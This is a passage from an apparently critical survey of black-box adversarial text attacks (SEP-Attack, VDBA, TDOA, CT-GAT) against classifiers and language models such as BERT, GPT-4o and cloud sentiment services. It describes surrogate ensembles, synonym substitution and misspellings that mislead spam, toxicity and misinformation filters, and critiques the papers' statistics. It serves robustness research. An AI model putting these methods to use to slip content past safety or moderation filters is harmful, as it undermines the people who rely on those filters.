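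Finally, some replacements change the meaning. The rules for positive reviews include replacing "average" with "mediocre" and, in the earlier version, "funny" with "laughable". WordNet lists these as synonyms, but a critic who calls a comedy laughable is usually insulting it, and a classifier that switches to "negative" may be right. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a paper on attacking a classifier of Twitter posts, rejects replacing "expensive" with "cheap" because it changes the meaning. A news story that misled all 63 classifiers calls the president "Chairman Bush", and another turns the company Nortel Networks into "Nortel Web". These changes keep the topic but make the stories false. Yuan and colleagues report no test with human readers, so the share of rules that preserve the meaning is unknown.

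I think the inference about bias is right for pairs such as "toilet" and "bathroom", but it doesn't follow for the whole list. A developer who used the rules to diagnose a classifier would have to sort them by hand.

### How far the results apply today

The attacker in these experiments knows the task and its labels, and uses the victim's training set both to train the surrogates and to score the rules. The experiments therefore don't show how well the attacks would transfer if the attacker had to collect other data.

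The classifiers are also old and tiny by current standards. Their capacity ranges from one to six layers, so we shouldn't assume that capacity would also rank last for large language models. Results from He and colleagues' mismatched copies suggest that size can matter more.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the factor-by-factor test on current language models. The nearest recent result on surrogates is in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), which uses a surrogate to choose which training texts to tamper with. Surrogates from the BERT family worked well against victims from that family, and LSTM surrogates generally worked less well, especially on IMDB. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues, although poisoning a model's training data is a different attack from altering the text a trained model classifies.

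*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) tests only three altered versions of one short text about bankruptcy. All three misled BERT and ELECTRA, another pretrained model, though ELECTRA's confidence in the wrong label was barely above 50%. None misled DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that one would expect to share its weaknesses. The paper concludes that such texts transfer across architectures, but three near-copies are far too few to support that.

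Other work measures how easily direct attacks succeed against classifiers of different sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that larger classifiers built on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models usually take more computation to attack, though size matters less for Qwen2.5. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that initial attack success rates fell with size for BERT and RoBERTa but rose for GPT-2. Neither result shows which surrogate an attacker should use, because two models can be equally hard to attack but have different weaknesses.

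Many current classifiers don't learn from a labelled dataset. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks large language models that receive only an instruction and the text to classify. If such a model was never trained on MR's labels, it could not have learned that "bathroom" occurs only in MR's positive reviews. Testing the 2021 rules on a model like this would be an easy way to separate the quirks of one dataset from weaknesses that language models share more widely.

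## SEP-Attack (2026): attacking a weighted group of surrogates

Yuan and colleagues searched for the best classifiers to put in an ensemble but gave every member equal weight. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights make little sense because some surrogates produce better adversarial texts than others. An attacker who could query the victim would learn better weights from its outputs, but without queries the attacker can't tell which surrogate resembles the victim. SEP-Attack therefore crafts texts under several weightings of the same surrogates and submits the ten that look most likely to transfer.

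### Choosing weightings that differ

With four surrogates, a weighting is a list of four numbers between 0 and 1. SEP-Attack draws many weightings at random and keeps four. Nearly identical weightings would lead to nearly identical adversarial texts, so the method chooses the four with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members differ from one another. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, used this model to stop recommendation systems from suggesting several nearly identical items.

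Picture each weighting as an arrow. Two arrows that point in almost the same direction span a thin parallelogram, and two that point in different directions span a wide one. The model makes the probability of a set S proportional to the square of the area, or volume, that its arrows span:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S), where L = W Wᵀ

Each row of W is a weighting, L holds the dot product of every pair of weightings, and L_S is the part of L for the weightings in the set S. With only two surrogates, the determinant of L_S is 0.64 for the weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) but 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), so the first pair is 64 times as probable.

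Turning these values into probabilities requires dividing by a constant. Liu and colleagues give this constant as det(L), but the standard one, given in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012), is det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix. With four surrogates, det(L) is zero whenever the attacker draws more than four weightings, so the printed formula divides by zero. This error doesn't matter if the program only looks for the set with the largest determinant. However, SEP-Attack can never keep more weightings than it has surrogates, because five arrows in four dimensions, for example, span no five-dimensional volume.

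The determinant also grows with the length of the arrows. This is useful in a recommendation system, where Chen, Zhang and Zhou set each arrow's length to the item's relevance to the user. In SEP-Attack, doubling all four weights doesn't change which word replacement scores best, but the length still affects which weightings are chosen. Four weightings that each give full weight to a different surrogate and none to the rest have a determinant of 1. Four that each leave out a different surrogate and give the other three full weight have a determinant of 9, the highest possible. So the procedure tends to mix several surrogates even where using one at a time would give more varied directions.

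The surrogates' weights are random numbers. They let the attacker hedge by trying several different mixtures of surrogates, one of which may happen to suit the victim. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as representing how transferable each surrogate's texts are, but that is an overstatement, because nothing in the procedure measures transfer.

### Building a candidate

For each weighting, the attack tries to lower a weighted confidence margin:

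δ(X) = Σₙ wₙ [ Mₙ(X, y) − max Mₙ(X, z) ]

Here wₙ is the weight of surrogate n, Mₙ(X, y) is the probability it gives to the true label y, and the second term is its highest probability for any other label z. A surrogate's margin is positive when it classifies the text correctly and negative when the text misleads it. If two surrogates have margins of 0.6 and −0.4, the weighted margin is 0.10 with weights of 0.5 each, but −0.20 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the search would keep looking for changes that mislead the first surrogate, but it would give this much less priority with the unequal weights.

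Like TextFooler, the attack first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the margin falls, but it does this on the surrogates, so it needs no queries to the victim. It then draws a random order in which the more important words tend to come first. The order is random so that the attack produces varied texts.

The formula for this step looks wrong, probably because a minus sign is missing. Liu and colleagues want to enlarge small differences between the words' scores before turning the scores into probabilities, but the printed formula shrinks them. If the scores span a range of 0.03, the formula multiplies them by 0.1, which makes the most important word only 0.3% more likely to come first than the least important. The paper also describes the order as a plain descending sort, which the scaling would not affect.

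Next, the attack works through the words in order and replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with whichever synonym lowers the margin most. It stops when the distance from the original passes 0.20, deliberately overshooting the final limit of 0.15. The paper doesn't define this distance, but its examples fit the share of words changed. If so, the attack would change about 40 words in a 200-word review and then restore about ten. To choose which to restore, it tries putting back each original word separately, keeps the restoration that leaves the margin lowest, and repeats this until the text is within the limit.

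This addresses a weakness in TextFooler. Deleting a word changes its context, so the resulting fall in confidence may poorly predict the effect of replacing the word with a synonym. SEP-Attack still uses deletions to set the order, but it decides which changes to keep by measuring what each one contributes to the altered text. It runs the whole procedure ten times for each weighting, starting each time from the previous result, which gives 40 candidates.

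The procedure does not stop searching once the surrogates misclassify the text. Nizar and Kobren found that continuing past the first success helped their question-answering attack transfer, and the same may be true here, but continuing also alters more of the text. Restoration ends as soon as a candidate is within the limit, so a long review will usually have close to 15% of its words changed, compared with the 3.8% that Lv and colleagues measured for TextFooler on IMDB with BERT.

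The published examples include word substitutions that change the meaning of the text. In one film review, "engaging" becomes "implicate", "circumstances" becomes "screenplays", and "good" performances become "adequate" ones. This last change weakens the praise that the classifier is supposed to detect. In a news story, an employers' "organisation" becomes "organisms". Liu and colleagues report no test with human readers and no similarity scores, so it is unknown how many of the successful attacks preserved the original meaning.

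### Why a flat low region should transfer

Testing all 40 candidates on the victim would take 40 queries, so SEP-Attack has to guess which will transfer, using an idea from image attacks. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) argues that an image can fool the surrogate by landing in a narrow dip in its score, where any small change would make the surrogate right again. Another model's score may have a similar shape, but the dip will be in a slightly different place.

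For example, suppose text A has a margin of −0.5 on the surrogate, but its near neighbours have margins of about +0.3. Text B has a margin of −0.3, and its neighbours are at −0.25. A looks like the stronger attack on the surrogate. But if the victim's scores are the surrogate's shifted by one small step, A gets about +0.3 and fails, while B gets −0.25 and succeeds. A text whose neighbours all have a margin of +0.1 is in a flat region, like B, but it fails on both models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) also argues, for images, that flatness helps only if the attack is strong.

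Qin and colleagues build this into the search. At every step, they find the small change to the adversarial image that would weaken the attack most, then improve the image against that worst case. They report a 22% improvement over a rival method in targeted attacks on Google's image-recognition service, where the goal is to make the service output one chosen label. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) also found that penalising large gradients around an image made attacks transfer better.

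The theory came later. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) still listed the lack of a theoretical basis as a limitation. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, then proved a bound that has roughly this form:

failure on victims ≤ failure on surrogates + sharpness + difference between surrogates and victims + remainder

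Sharpness is how much the attack's failure rises at the worst nearby point. The third term is the important one for an attacker without queries, because a flat region of low failure on the wrong surrogates guarantees nothing about the victim. The remainder includes a term that shrinks as the number of surrogates grows. With four surrogates and 95% confidence, that term alone is at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 means certain failure. The bound therefore helps identify which factors matter, but it concerns images rather than text and guarantees almost nothing for an ensemble as small as SEP-Attack's.

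For text, Liu and colleagues create a candidate's neighbours by swapping one altered word at a time for its closest synonym. They average the margin over these neighbours, weighting the surrogates equally, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest averages. The number of neighbours is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a 215-word review gets five and any text of up to 50 words gets only one. A single randomly chosen neighbour gives very little evidence of whether a region is flat.

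### Success with any of ten texts

An attack on a text counts as a success if at least one of K submitted candidates misleads the victim. Liu and colleagues set K to 10 and count only texts that the victim originally classified correctly. They report no result for K = 1 in their tables, though they say the attack remains effective with five submissions. If at least one of ten candidates succeeds for 58.8% of texts, a single candidate's average success rate could be anywhere from 5.9% to 58.8%.

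The main experiment uses BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a TextCNN (a convolutional network like the WordCNN). When one is the victim, the other four are the surrogates. The paper compares SEP-Attack with two other transfer attacks, HAWR and Ensemble, and with six query-based attacks that get 100 queries each. HAWR is the paper's name for the word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues. Ensemble comes from Kwon and Lee's *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems* (2023) and runs TextFooler on a group of surrogates.

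The table shows success rates in per cent on 500 texts from each dataset. Each cell gives the rates against BERT, the LSTM and the TextCNN, in that order. The first column gives the highest rate among the six query-based attacks for each victim.

| Texts | Best query-based attack, 100 queries | Ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 63.1 / 76.1 / 71.9 | 19.1 / 26.2 / 22.2 | 38.0 / 49.5 / 45.6 | 70.2 / 78.5 / 75.9 |
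| AG News | 40.5 / 50.7 / 49.2 | 12.7 / 6.4 / 16.3 | 22.4 / 23.5 / 22.2 | 58.8 / 63.2 / 63.7 |
| Yelp | 45.9 / 61.4 / 62.0 | 27.5 / 30.0 / 27.0 | 42.7 / 52.8 / 52.7 | 93.0 / 93.6 / 82.9 |
| IMDB | 45.4 / 61.6 / 56.9 | 37.4 / 46.5 / 53.0 | 25.9 / 65.7 / 57.7 | 99.1 / 99.5 / 98.8 |

SEP-Attack comes first in every case, usually leading the other transfer attacks by more than 25 points. Some of that lead may come from the success rule. All three transfer attacks get ten tries, but TextFooler and fixed replacement rules normally produce only one altered text per original. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they used the other nine tries for these baselines. If each baseline had only one text to submit, SEP-Attack had ten chances to succeed while the baselines had one.

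The limit of 100 queries also distorts the comparison on long texts. On an IMDB review, TextFooler usually runs out of queries before it finishes ranking the words, which helps explain why it succeeds against BERT only 7.1% of the time. With several times as many queries, it misled BERT on most IMDB reviews in tests by Lv and colleagues. The MR results are a fairer test, since TextFooler needs only about 100 queries there. SEP-Attack still beats the best query-based attack on MR by two to seven points, which is impressive for a method that gets a tenth of the queries and no feedback while crafting its adversarial texts.

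The TextCNN's accuracy on MR before any attack is oddly high, at 94.6%. The WordCNN in Lv and colleagues' experiments reached 78.0%, and better training would not easily explain such a large gap between similar networks. The test reviews may have overlapped with the training data, in which case the MR success rates might not hold for new reviews.

### Defended models, online services and language models

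Liu and colleagues also attacked two defended versions of BERT. The first had been trained on adversarial texts made with the HotFlip attack. SEP-Attack misled it on 33.3% of AG News articles and 85.4% of IMDB reviews. Liu and colleagues stress that these rates beat all the other attacks, by 3.3 and 40.2 points. But the defence cut SEP-Attack's success on AG News from 58.8% to 33.3% while lowering the model's accuracy by only 1.4 points, so it works fairly well for short texts.

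SHIELD, the other defence, replaces the classifier's last layer with several output layers and combines them partly at random. SEP-Attack succeeded against it 47.1% of the time on AG News and 97.9% on IMDB. A random defence may be poorly suited to the any-of-ten rule, because each extra submission is another chance for the random combination to misclassify the text.

The other victims were outside models: sentiment services from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud (tested on 100 Yelp reviews) and three language models. The surrogates were ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the TextCNN.

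| Victim | Texts | Ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Yelp | 18.6 | 9.8 | 64.1 |
| Google Cloud | Yelp | 16.5 | 18.6 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 10.3 | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yelp | 9.1 | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 16.5 | 20.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Yelp | 16.8 | 22.3 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | AG News | 12.8 | 15.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yelp | 16.3 | 14.5 | 64.4 |

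These results are the paper's best evidence that the attack transfers. In the main experiment, the surrogates and the victim presumably learned from the same training set, and when the victim was BERT, the ensemble included two closely related models. The attacker has neither advantage against a commercial service. SEP-Attack's success on Yelp drops from 93.0% against BERT to between 64% and 75%, but the attack remains strong. The language models are old by 2026 standards, and two are small, so the figures can't be applied to current models.

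Against Google Cloud, SEP-Attack also beats the best query-based attack, with a success rate of 75.3% compared to 37.1%. On Alibaba Cloud, it leads by 64.1% to 59.8%. Those percentages fit 59 and 55 successes out of 92 reviews, a difference of only four reviews.

The HAWR column gives some evidence on whether replacement rules exploit the quirks of one dataset. The language models' accuracy on AG News, between 75.0% and 82.4%, suggests that they worked from instructions and were not trained on its labels. On Yelp, the rules are only a quarter to a half as successful against the language models as against BERT, while SEP-Attack keeps at least two thirds of its success. The rules lose much less of their success on AG News. One would expect this if the sentiment rules depend heavily on accidental word counts and the news rules don't, although the language models may differ from BERT in other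 ways that matter.

### Which parts of the method matter

The paper's tests of individual components, all against BERT, suggest that the weightings and the flat-region test contribute little. Replacing the determinantal point process with random weightings lowers success on AG News from 58.8% to 57.3%, a difference of about seven texts. Dropping the flat-region test lowers it to 58.4%, a difference of about two texts.

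On Yelp, the same table gives 89.7% with random weightings, 92.7% without the flat-region test and 99.1% for the full method. The 99.1% is almost certainly a mistake, because three other tables give 93.0% for the same experiment and 99.1% is the result for IMDB. With 93.0%, the determinantal point process adds 3.3 points and the flat-region test adds 0.3. A separate test varied the number of neighbours from none to 30% of the text's length, and success changed by no more than 0.6 points on either dataset. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take these results as proof that the selection step works.

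The weak effect doesn't refute the flat-region argument. SEP-Attack submits a quarter of its candidates, so selection would have to be very poor to exclude every good one. Selection would matter most with a single submission, which the paper doesn't report.

Overshooting the limit and then restoring words has a much larger effect. When the attack could go only as far as 0.175 before restoring words, it succeeded on 50.2% of AG News articles and 86.7% of Yelp reviews. Raising this to 0.200 increased the rates to 58.8% and 93.0%. Raising it again to 0.225 added only about a percentage point and increased the running time on AG News from 20.6 to 30 seconds. SEP-Attack's success therefore seems to come more from searching thoroughly on the surrogates than from how it weights them.

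The paper criticizes earlier ensembles for treating all surrogates equally, but it never runs its own search with equal weights and ten submissions. The random weightings in the ablation don't replace this comparison, because they already vary from one candidate to the next.

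## VDBA (2025): surrogates built only from the texts to be attacked

SEP-Attack needs surrogates trained for the victim's task, so someone has to label training data for them. *No Query, No Access* (2025), by Wenqiang Wang and colleagues, removes this requirement with the Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack (VDBA). The attacker has only the texts they want to alter. They don't query the victim while preparing the attack, and they have neither its training data nor the labels it gives to any text. This excludes three of the four kinds of access that an attack described as using "no queries" may still have. VDBA also limits the fourth by choosing a single altered version of each text, whereas SEP-Attack submits ten.

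The setting is realistic in that any attacker has the texts they want to alter. But VDBA learns from a collection of texts that it sorts into groups, so a single text isn't enough. A spammer with a thousand messages has such a collection, but someone with one fake news article would have to add other articles, which might not resemble it closely enough.

### From unlabelled texts to surrogates

VDBA first runs each text through a public pretrained model, which turns it into a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that lie close together. A clustering program then splits the vectors into two groups, and the attacker uses the group numbers as labels without needing to know what the texts in each group have in common.

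The attacker trains a classifier on these labels as the first surrogate. VDBA then splits the texts again to get new labels and trains further surrogates on those. It runs several existing attack methods on each surrogate to produce altered versions of every text. For each text, it chooses one version based on how well it attacks the surrogates and how similar it is to the original.

A surrogate made this way can be very accurate on its own labels and still be useless. The labels come from the positions of the vectors, so a classifier built on a similar pretrained model should learn them easily. Its accuracy measures only how well it reproduces the clustering. The clusters may be unrelated to the victim's categories, and the attacker has no labels to check this with.

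For example, film reviews may fall into one group about comedies and another about war films. To move a review out of the war group, an attack might replace "battle" or "soldier", which has little effect on whether the review is positive. The same attack could work well against a victim that sorts films by genre. VDBA therefore depends on the public model arranging texts roughly by what matters for the victim's task.

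### The assumption that carries the method

The victim usually has more than two categories. VDBA assumes that its two groups are broad versions of them, and that a text pushed out of a broad class also leaves the victim's narrower class. If G is the surrogate and F the victim, the assumption is

if G(X′) ≠ G(X), then F(X′) ≠ F(X)

For example, a victim might sort messages into sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, while the surrogate has learned to separate positive from negative messages. Joy and love are both positive. If an altered version of a joyful message really belongs in the negative class, it can no longer be joy, so the victim's label must have changed.

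This argument requires that each narrow class lie entirely inside one broad class, and that the surrogate put each text, original and altered, in the broad class that contains the victim's label for it. The second condition is harder to meet. An adversarial text is supposed to keep its meaning, so a joyful message should still be joyful after the change. If the surrogate labels it negative, the surrogate has made a mistake, and the attack works only if the victim makes a similar one. The relation between broad and narrow classes can't guarantee that the victim will make the mistake, only that the narrow label will change if it does.

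The first condition can also fail. *No Query, No Access* discusses one such case, in which the clustering labels a neutral text as positive. SST5, one of the paper's two main datasets, has film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. If each sentence had a position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the victim changed its label at 20, 40, 60 and 80, neutral sentences would lie between 40 and 60. If the two clusters met at 50, the boundary would run through the middle of the neutral class.

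To change the surrogate's label, the attack must move a very positive sentence from 90 to below 50. This also takes it below 80, so the victim's label changes too. But a neutral sentence at 55 only has to fall to 49 for the surrogate's label to change from positive to negative, and at 49 the victim still labels it neutral. The attack then succeeds on the surrogate but fails on the victim, even though both models place the sentence at exactly the same point on the scale.

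VDBA's additional surrogates are meant to help with texts near a boundary. Suppose a second surrogate divides the upper half of the scale at 75. Moving the sentence from 55 to 76 would change it from neutral to positive, so this surrogate succeeds where the first one failed. But a sentence that starts at 62 is already positive, so moving it to 76 doesn't change its label, while the first surrogate succeeds by moving it below 50, which makes it neutral. The better surrogate depends on the victim's boundaries, which the attacker doesn't know.

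### What the theorem proves

Theorem 4.2 in the paper supports the use of several surrogates. It says that with more of them, the best one is more likely to produce a text that misleads the victim. The proof assumes that the surrogates succeed or fail independently. If surrogate i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independence gives

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With four surrogates that each succeed 25% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68.4%.

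The surrogates' successes are unlikely to be independent, because VDBA trains all the surrogates on the same texts and takes their labels from the same public model. If that model misses the distinction that the victim's labels depend on, the surrogates will tend to fail together. Suppose that half the texts are impossible to attack and that each surrogate independently has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of the others. The average success rate of a single surrogate is again 25%, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds is only 46.9%. If all four surrogates always succeeded on the same texts, that chance would be just 25%.

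The theorem's direction holds without the independence assumption, because adding a surrogate can't undo the success of another. But how much the extra surrogates help depends on that assumption.

A larger problem for the attacker is that the theorem concerns the best surrogate, which can be identified only by knowing which text misled the victim. An attacker who submits one of the four texts at random succeeds 25% of the time, the same as with one surrogate. In the independent case, at least one of the texts works 68.4% of the time. A random choice finds a working text in about 37% of those cases, so the extra surrogates help only if VDBA's selection rule does better than that.

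The rule uses two criteria: how well a text attacks the surrogates and how similar it is to the original. The first relies on the usual argument for a surrogate ensemble. The second makes it more likely that a reader will see the same meaning, but it may exclude texts with the kind of further changes that helped Nizar and Kobren's attack transfer.

So the theorem is an argument for producing varied candidates. The case for submitting a particular one has to come from the experiments.

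### The 52.08% is not an improvement

*No Query, No Access* claims in its abstract "an ASR improvement of 52.08%" on SST5 and Emotion, the dataset with the six labels above. ASR is the attack success rate. This could mean that VDBA's rate is 52.08 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's, or about one and a half times as high.

Neither is true. The 52.08% is VDBA's own success rate against a DistilBERT victim on SST5. The best of the other attacks reached 46.11% there, so VDBA is ahead by 5.97 points, or about 13% in relative terms. That is a good result for an attacker who starts without labels, but it is not the result the abstract reports.

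Part of the lead may also come from tuning. VDBA chose the number of iterations and the number of attack methods by comparing success rates on the victims, which an attacker in its own setting couldn't do.

Choosing the best of several measured rates also tends to overstate performance. If five settings were equally good and each measured rate had an independent random error of about two points, the highest rate would be about 2.3 points too high on average. This example doesn't show how large the effect is for VDBA, but it could matter when the lead is six points.

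SST5 also makes success easier in one respect. On a dataset with only positive and negative labels, an attack has to reverse the victim's judgement, whereas with five labels, moving a sentence from "positive" to "very positive" is enough. That change might matter to a company that averages its customers' review scores, but it is a much smaller error than calling a favourable review negative, and the success rate does not distinguish between them. VDBA's 52.08% is therefore little guide to how it would compare with SEP-Attack, whose film-review tests on MR have only two labels.

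### Five texts, and a victim with other categories

In another experiment, VDBA had only five texts to learn from. It misled a DistilBERT victim on Emotion 27.35% of the time.

Five texts can be split into two groups in only 15 ways, and one group always has just one or two texts. Splitting the larger group again leaves at most four texts to train on. The victim has six emotion classes, so at least one has no example among the five texts. A surrogate can hardly learn much about emotions from this. If it still guides the attack to useful words, most of its knowledge must come from the public pretrained model.

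The 27.35% may instead arise because some of the victim's labels change after almost any alteration. Replacing a few words at random with synonyms would also mislead a classifier some of the time, particularly one that has to distinguish joy from love. The figure is evidence for VDBA only to the extent that it exceeds the success rate of randomly replacing the same number of words.

VDBA's rate can fall below 27.35% when its data are scarce or unsuitable. It was 19.37% against a victim trained on TREC6, a collection of questions sorted into six types by the kind of answer expected, such as a person, a place or a number.

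The broad-class assumption may explain the low figure. "Where was Mozart born?" and "When was Mozart born?" have the same subject, so a general-purpose model may give them similar vectors and put them in one cluster. The victim should put them in different classes, because the answer to one is a place and the answer to the other is a date. Moving either question out of a cluster about composers wouldn't necessarily change the type of answer it needs. Sentiment and emotion suit the assumption better, because their narrow classes mostly fit under "positive" and "negative".

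### Language models as victims

VDBA's highest success rate against a large language model was 45.99%. The models attacked were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Alibaba's Qwen2. *No Query, No Access* doesn't give the size of the Qwen2 model, an important omission because Alibaba released versions ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The abstract's statement that the attack reached this rate "even without access to the API" applies only to how the attacker made the texts. All three models are from 2024, and both companies have released stronger ones since, so the 45.99% may not hold for current models.

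As with LDA, a changed output may be due to randomness rather than the attack. Many language models are set up to choose their words partly at random, so they may label the same borderline sentence "neutral" once and "positive" the next time. Submitting each unaltered text twice would show how many labels change without an attack.

### Adding the victim's labels

A follow-up with the same first author also uses clusters, but lets the attacker query the victim. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider victims whose set of labels isn't fixed. A classifier may give one text a single emotion and another text three, and a language model told to choose among six emotions may answer "happy", which isn't one of them. Their attack, the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA), uses broad clusters to turn these changing outputs into a fixed set of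 labels.

In TDOA, the attacker has 50 of the texts to be attacked and queries the victim for labels for each one. A public model then makes one vector from each text and another from its labels. TDOA joins the two vectors, clusters the results, and trains a surrogate to predict the cluster from the text alone. This takes far fewer queries than the thousands that He and colleagues used to copy a classifier, but TDOA still queries the victim to label training data, so it and VDBA belong in different categories of access.

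The labels help keep the clusters from following the wrong distinction, such as topic instead of emotion. Suppose two messages about the same football match express joy and anger, and their text vectors are 0.2 apart. A third message expresses joy about a wedding, and its text vector is 0.8 from that of the joyful football message. Clustering the texts alone would tend to group the two football messages. Appending label vectors, with joy and anger 1.0 apart, increases the distance between the football messages to √(0.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.02, while the two joyful messages stay 0.8 apart. Clustering is then more likely to group the two joyful messages.

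TDOA also pushes each text towards the cluster whose label is farthest from it in meaning, whereas an ordinary attack would accept any change of cluster. On the scale used for SST5, this can help avoid texts that barely cross the surrogate's boundary and that the victim still assigns to their original class. It probably also requires larger changes to the text.

Wang and colleagues keep the assumption about broad and narrow classes and extend it to victims that give several labels. In one of their examples, a message has the labels joy, surprise and love, and they expect that moving it out of the positive class will also remove these narrower labels. That is reasonable for joy and love, but surprise can also be negative. The altered message might be labelled surprise and sadness. The surrogate's label would then have changed completely, while the victim would still output one of its original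 three.

For language models, TDOA counts any change of label as a success. These models can invent labels, so a change from "joy" to "happy" would count even though both words describe the same emotion. A fair count would require first merging labels that mean the same thing.

With one query per text, TDOA's success rate in this setting reached 50.81% and exceeded 40% on several language models. The victims included GPT-4.1, a later model than any that VDBA was tested on. Against ordinary classifiers with fixed labels, the highest rate was 82.68%. The gap of about five points between TDOA's 50.81% and VDBA's 45.99% does not isolate the effect of the victim's labels, because the two figures are the best results from different sets of experiments and TDOA also chooses targets differently. Measuring that effect would require running the same attack on the same victims, once with clusters made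 from the texts alone and once with the victim's labels included.

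## CT-GAT (2023) and Q-faker (2025): generating adversarial texts instead of searching for them

Most of the attacks described so far search for an adversarial text by trying word replacements on a model and keeping the ones that lower its confidence. A generator instead writes the altered text one token after another, and can add, drop or misspell words. CT-GAT trains a generator on adversarial texts that earlier attacks produced, so the attacker needs no surrogate for the victim's task. Q-faker uses a surrogate to steer the word choices of an ordinary language model, which it leaves unchanged.

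### CT-GAT: learning from earlier attacks

*CT-GAT* (Lv, Dai and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that classifiers for different tasks share weaknesses. For example, replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet can hide a word from both a spam filter and a sentiment classifier. (The first author is not the Lv of BufferSearch.)

Their generator is BART, a language model that learned in pretraining to restore damaged texts. They train it further on pairs of texts, each made up of an original and an altered version that misled some classifier. Training maximises

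Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, X)

where X is the original and uᵢ is the i-th token of the altered version. Translation systems learn in the same way from pairs of sentences in two languages.

The pairs come from TCAB, a public collection of attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attacks cover hate speech detection and sentiment analysis, with three datasets for each. Some replace words, some misspell them, and some do both. CT-GAT therefore still depends on surrogates, but ones that others had already trained and attacked.

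TextFooler checks every change against a similarity threshold. CT-GAT has no explicit limit and learns how much to change from its training pairs. The attacker can get larger changes by raising the sampling temperature, but this may make the text unreadable.

### Results on new tasks

Lv, Dai and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for five tasks from Advbench, a benchmark of security-related datasets. The generator's training data didn't cover misinformation, disinformation, spam or sensitive information, but it did cover toxic language, since half of the training datasets concern hate speech. The researchers replaced the toxic language dataset HSOL with Founta because the generator had been trained on HSOL.

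The table gives success rates in per cent. The first column of rates gives the highest rate among the other attacks on each dataset, and the third gives the rate for a version of CT-GAT that learned only from word replacements. The last column gives the average number of queries for the full version of CT-GAT.

| Task | Dataset | Best other attack | CT-GAT | CT-GAT, words only | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
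| Misinformation | LUN | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 92.7 |
| Misinformation | SATNews | 30.6 | 39.0 | 1.5 | 69.6 |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | 43.0 | 56.2 | 19.5 | 54.5 |
| Disinformation | CGFake | 97.2 | 99.2 | 69.3 | 6.4 |
| Toxic language | Founta | 97.0 | 99.3 | 90.3 | 39.0 |
| Toxic language | Jigsaw2018 | 64.2 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 34.9 |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 2.2 | 14.8 | 3.1 | 59.4 |
| Spam | Enron | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 38.8 |
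| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 90.3 | 88.0 | 53.0 | 19.1 |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 92.4 | 86.8 | 42.0 | 26.9 |

CT-GAT has the highest success rate on seven of the ten datasets and is within six points of the highest on the other three. But much of its success depends on misspellings, especially on datasets that don't involve toxic language. One published example has accented letters in five of its eight words, and a filter could remove the accents before the text reaches the classifier.

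Lv, Dai and colleagues tested a similar defence, a second generator that learned to turn adversarial texts back into the originals. On CGFake, it cut the success rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, from 41.7% to 1.25%. The success rate of BERT-Attack, which replaces whole words, fell only from 94.6% to 92.75%. They didn't test the defence against CT-GAT, so it is unclear how much of CT-GAT's advantage would remain.

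### What the queries are for

The CT-GAT paper lists the lack of interaction with the victim as a limitation, yet reports up to 93 queries per text. The generator can write many versions of a text, and the attacker submits them until one works. The attacker uses the victim's answers to decide when to stop, but they don't affect what the generator writes. CT-GAT is therefore a transfer attack with many tries, often far more than the ten that SEP-Attack allows.

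Lv, Dai and colleagues describe the query counts as averages for successful attacks, but they also list 928.58 queries for PWWS on Enron, where its success rate was 0.0%. The averages therefore probably include failures. If so, dividing the average query count by the success rate gives the number of submissions per success, which is about 6 on CGFake, 22 on EDENCE, 400 on SpamAssassin and 920 on Enron. First submissions should succeed somewhat more often than the average submission, because the easiest texts succeed early and later submissions are for harder texts.

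### Does learning from several tasks help?

To test this, Lv, Dai and colleagues trained the words-only generator on one hate speech dataset, then on all three, and finally on those plus the three sentiment datasets. Adding the sentiment datasets raised the attack's success rate from 70.5% to 73.8% on Jigsaw2018, from 94.8% to 95.8% on Founta, and from 46.8% to 52.0% on a further collection of tweets.

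These gains are small and may come from the extra training pairs instead of the second task. On the tweets, the generator trained on a single dataset did best, at 85.5%. The main table gives stronger evidence that weaknesses carry over between tasks, because it shows that a generator trained on hate speech and sentiment also works on sensitive information and fake reviews.
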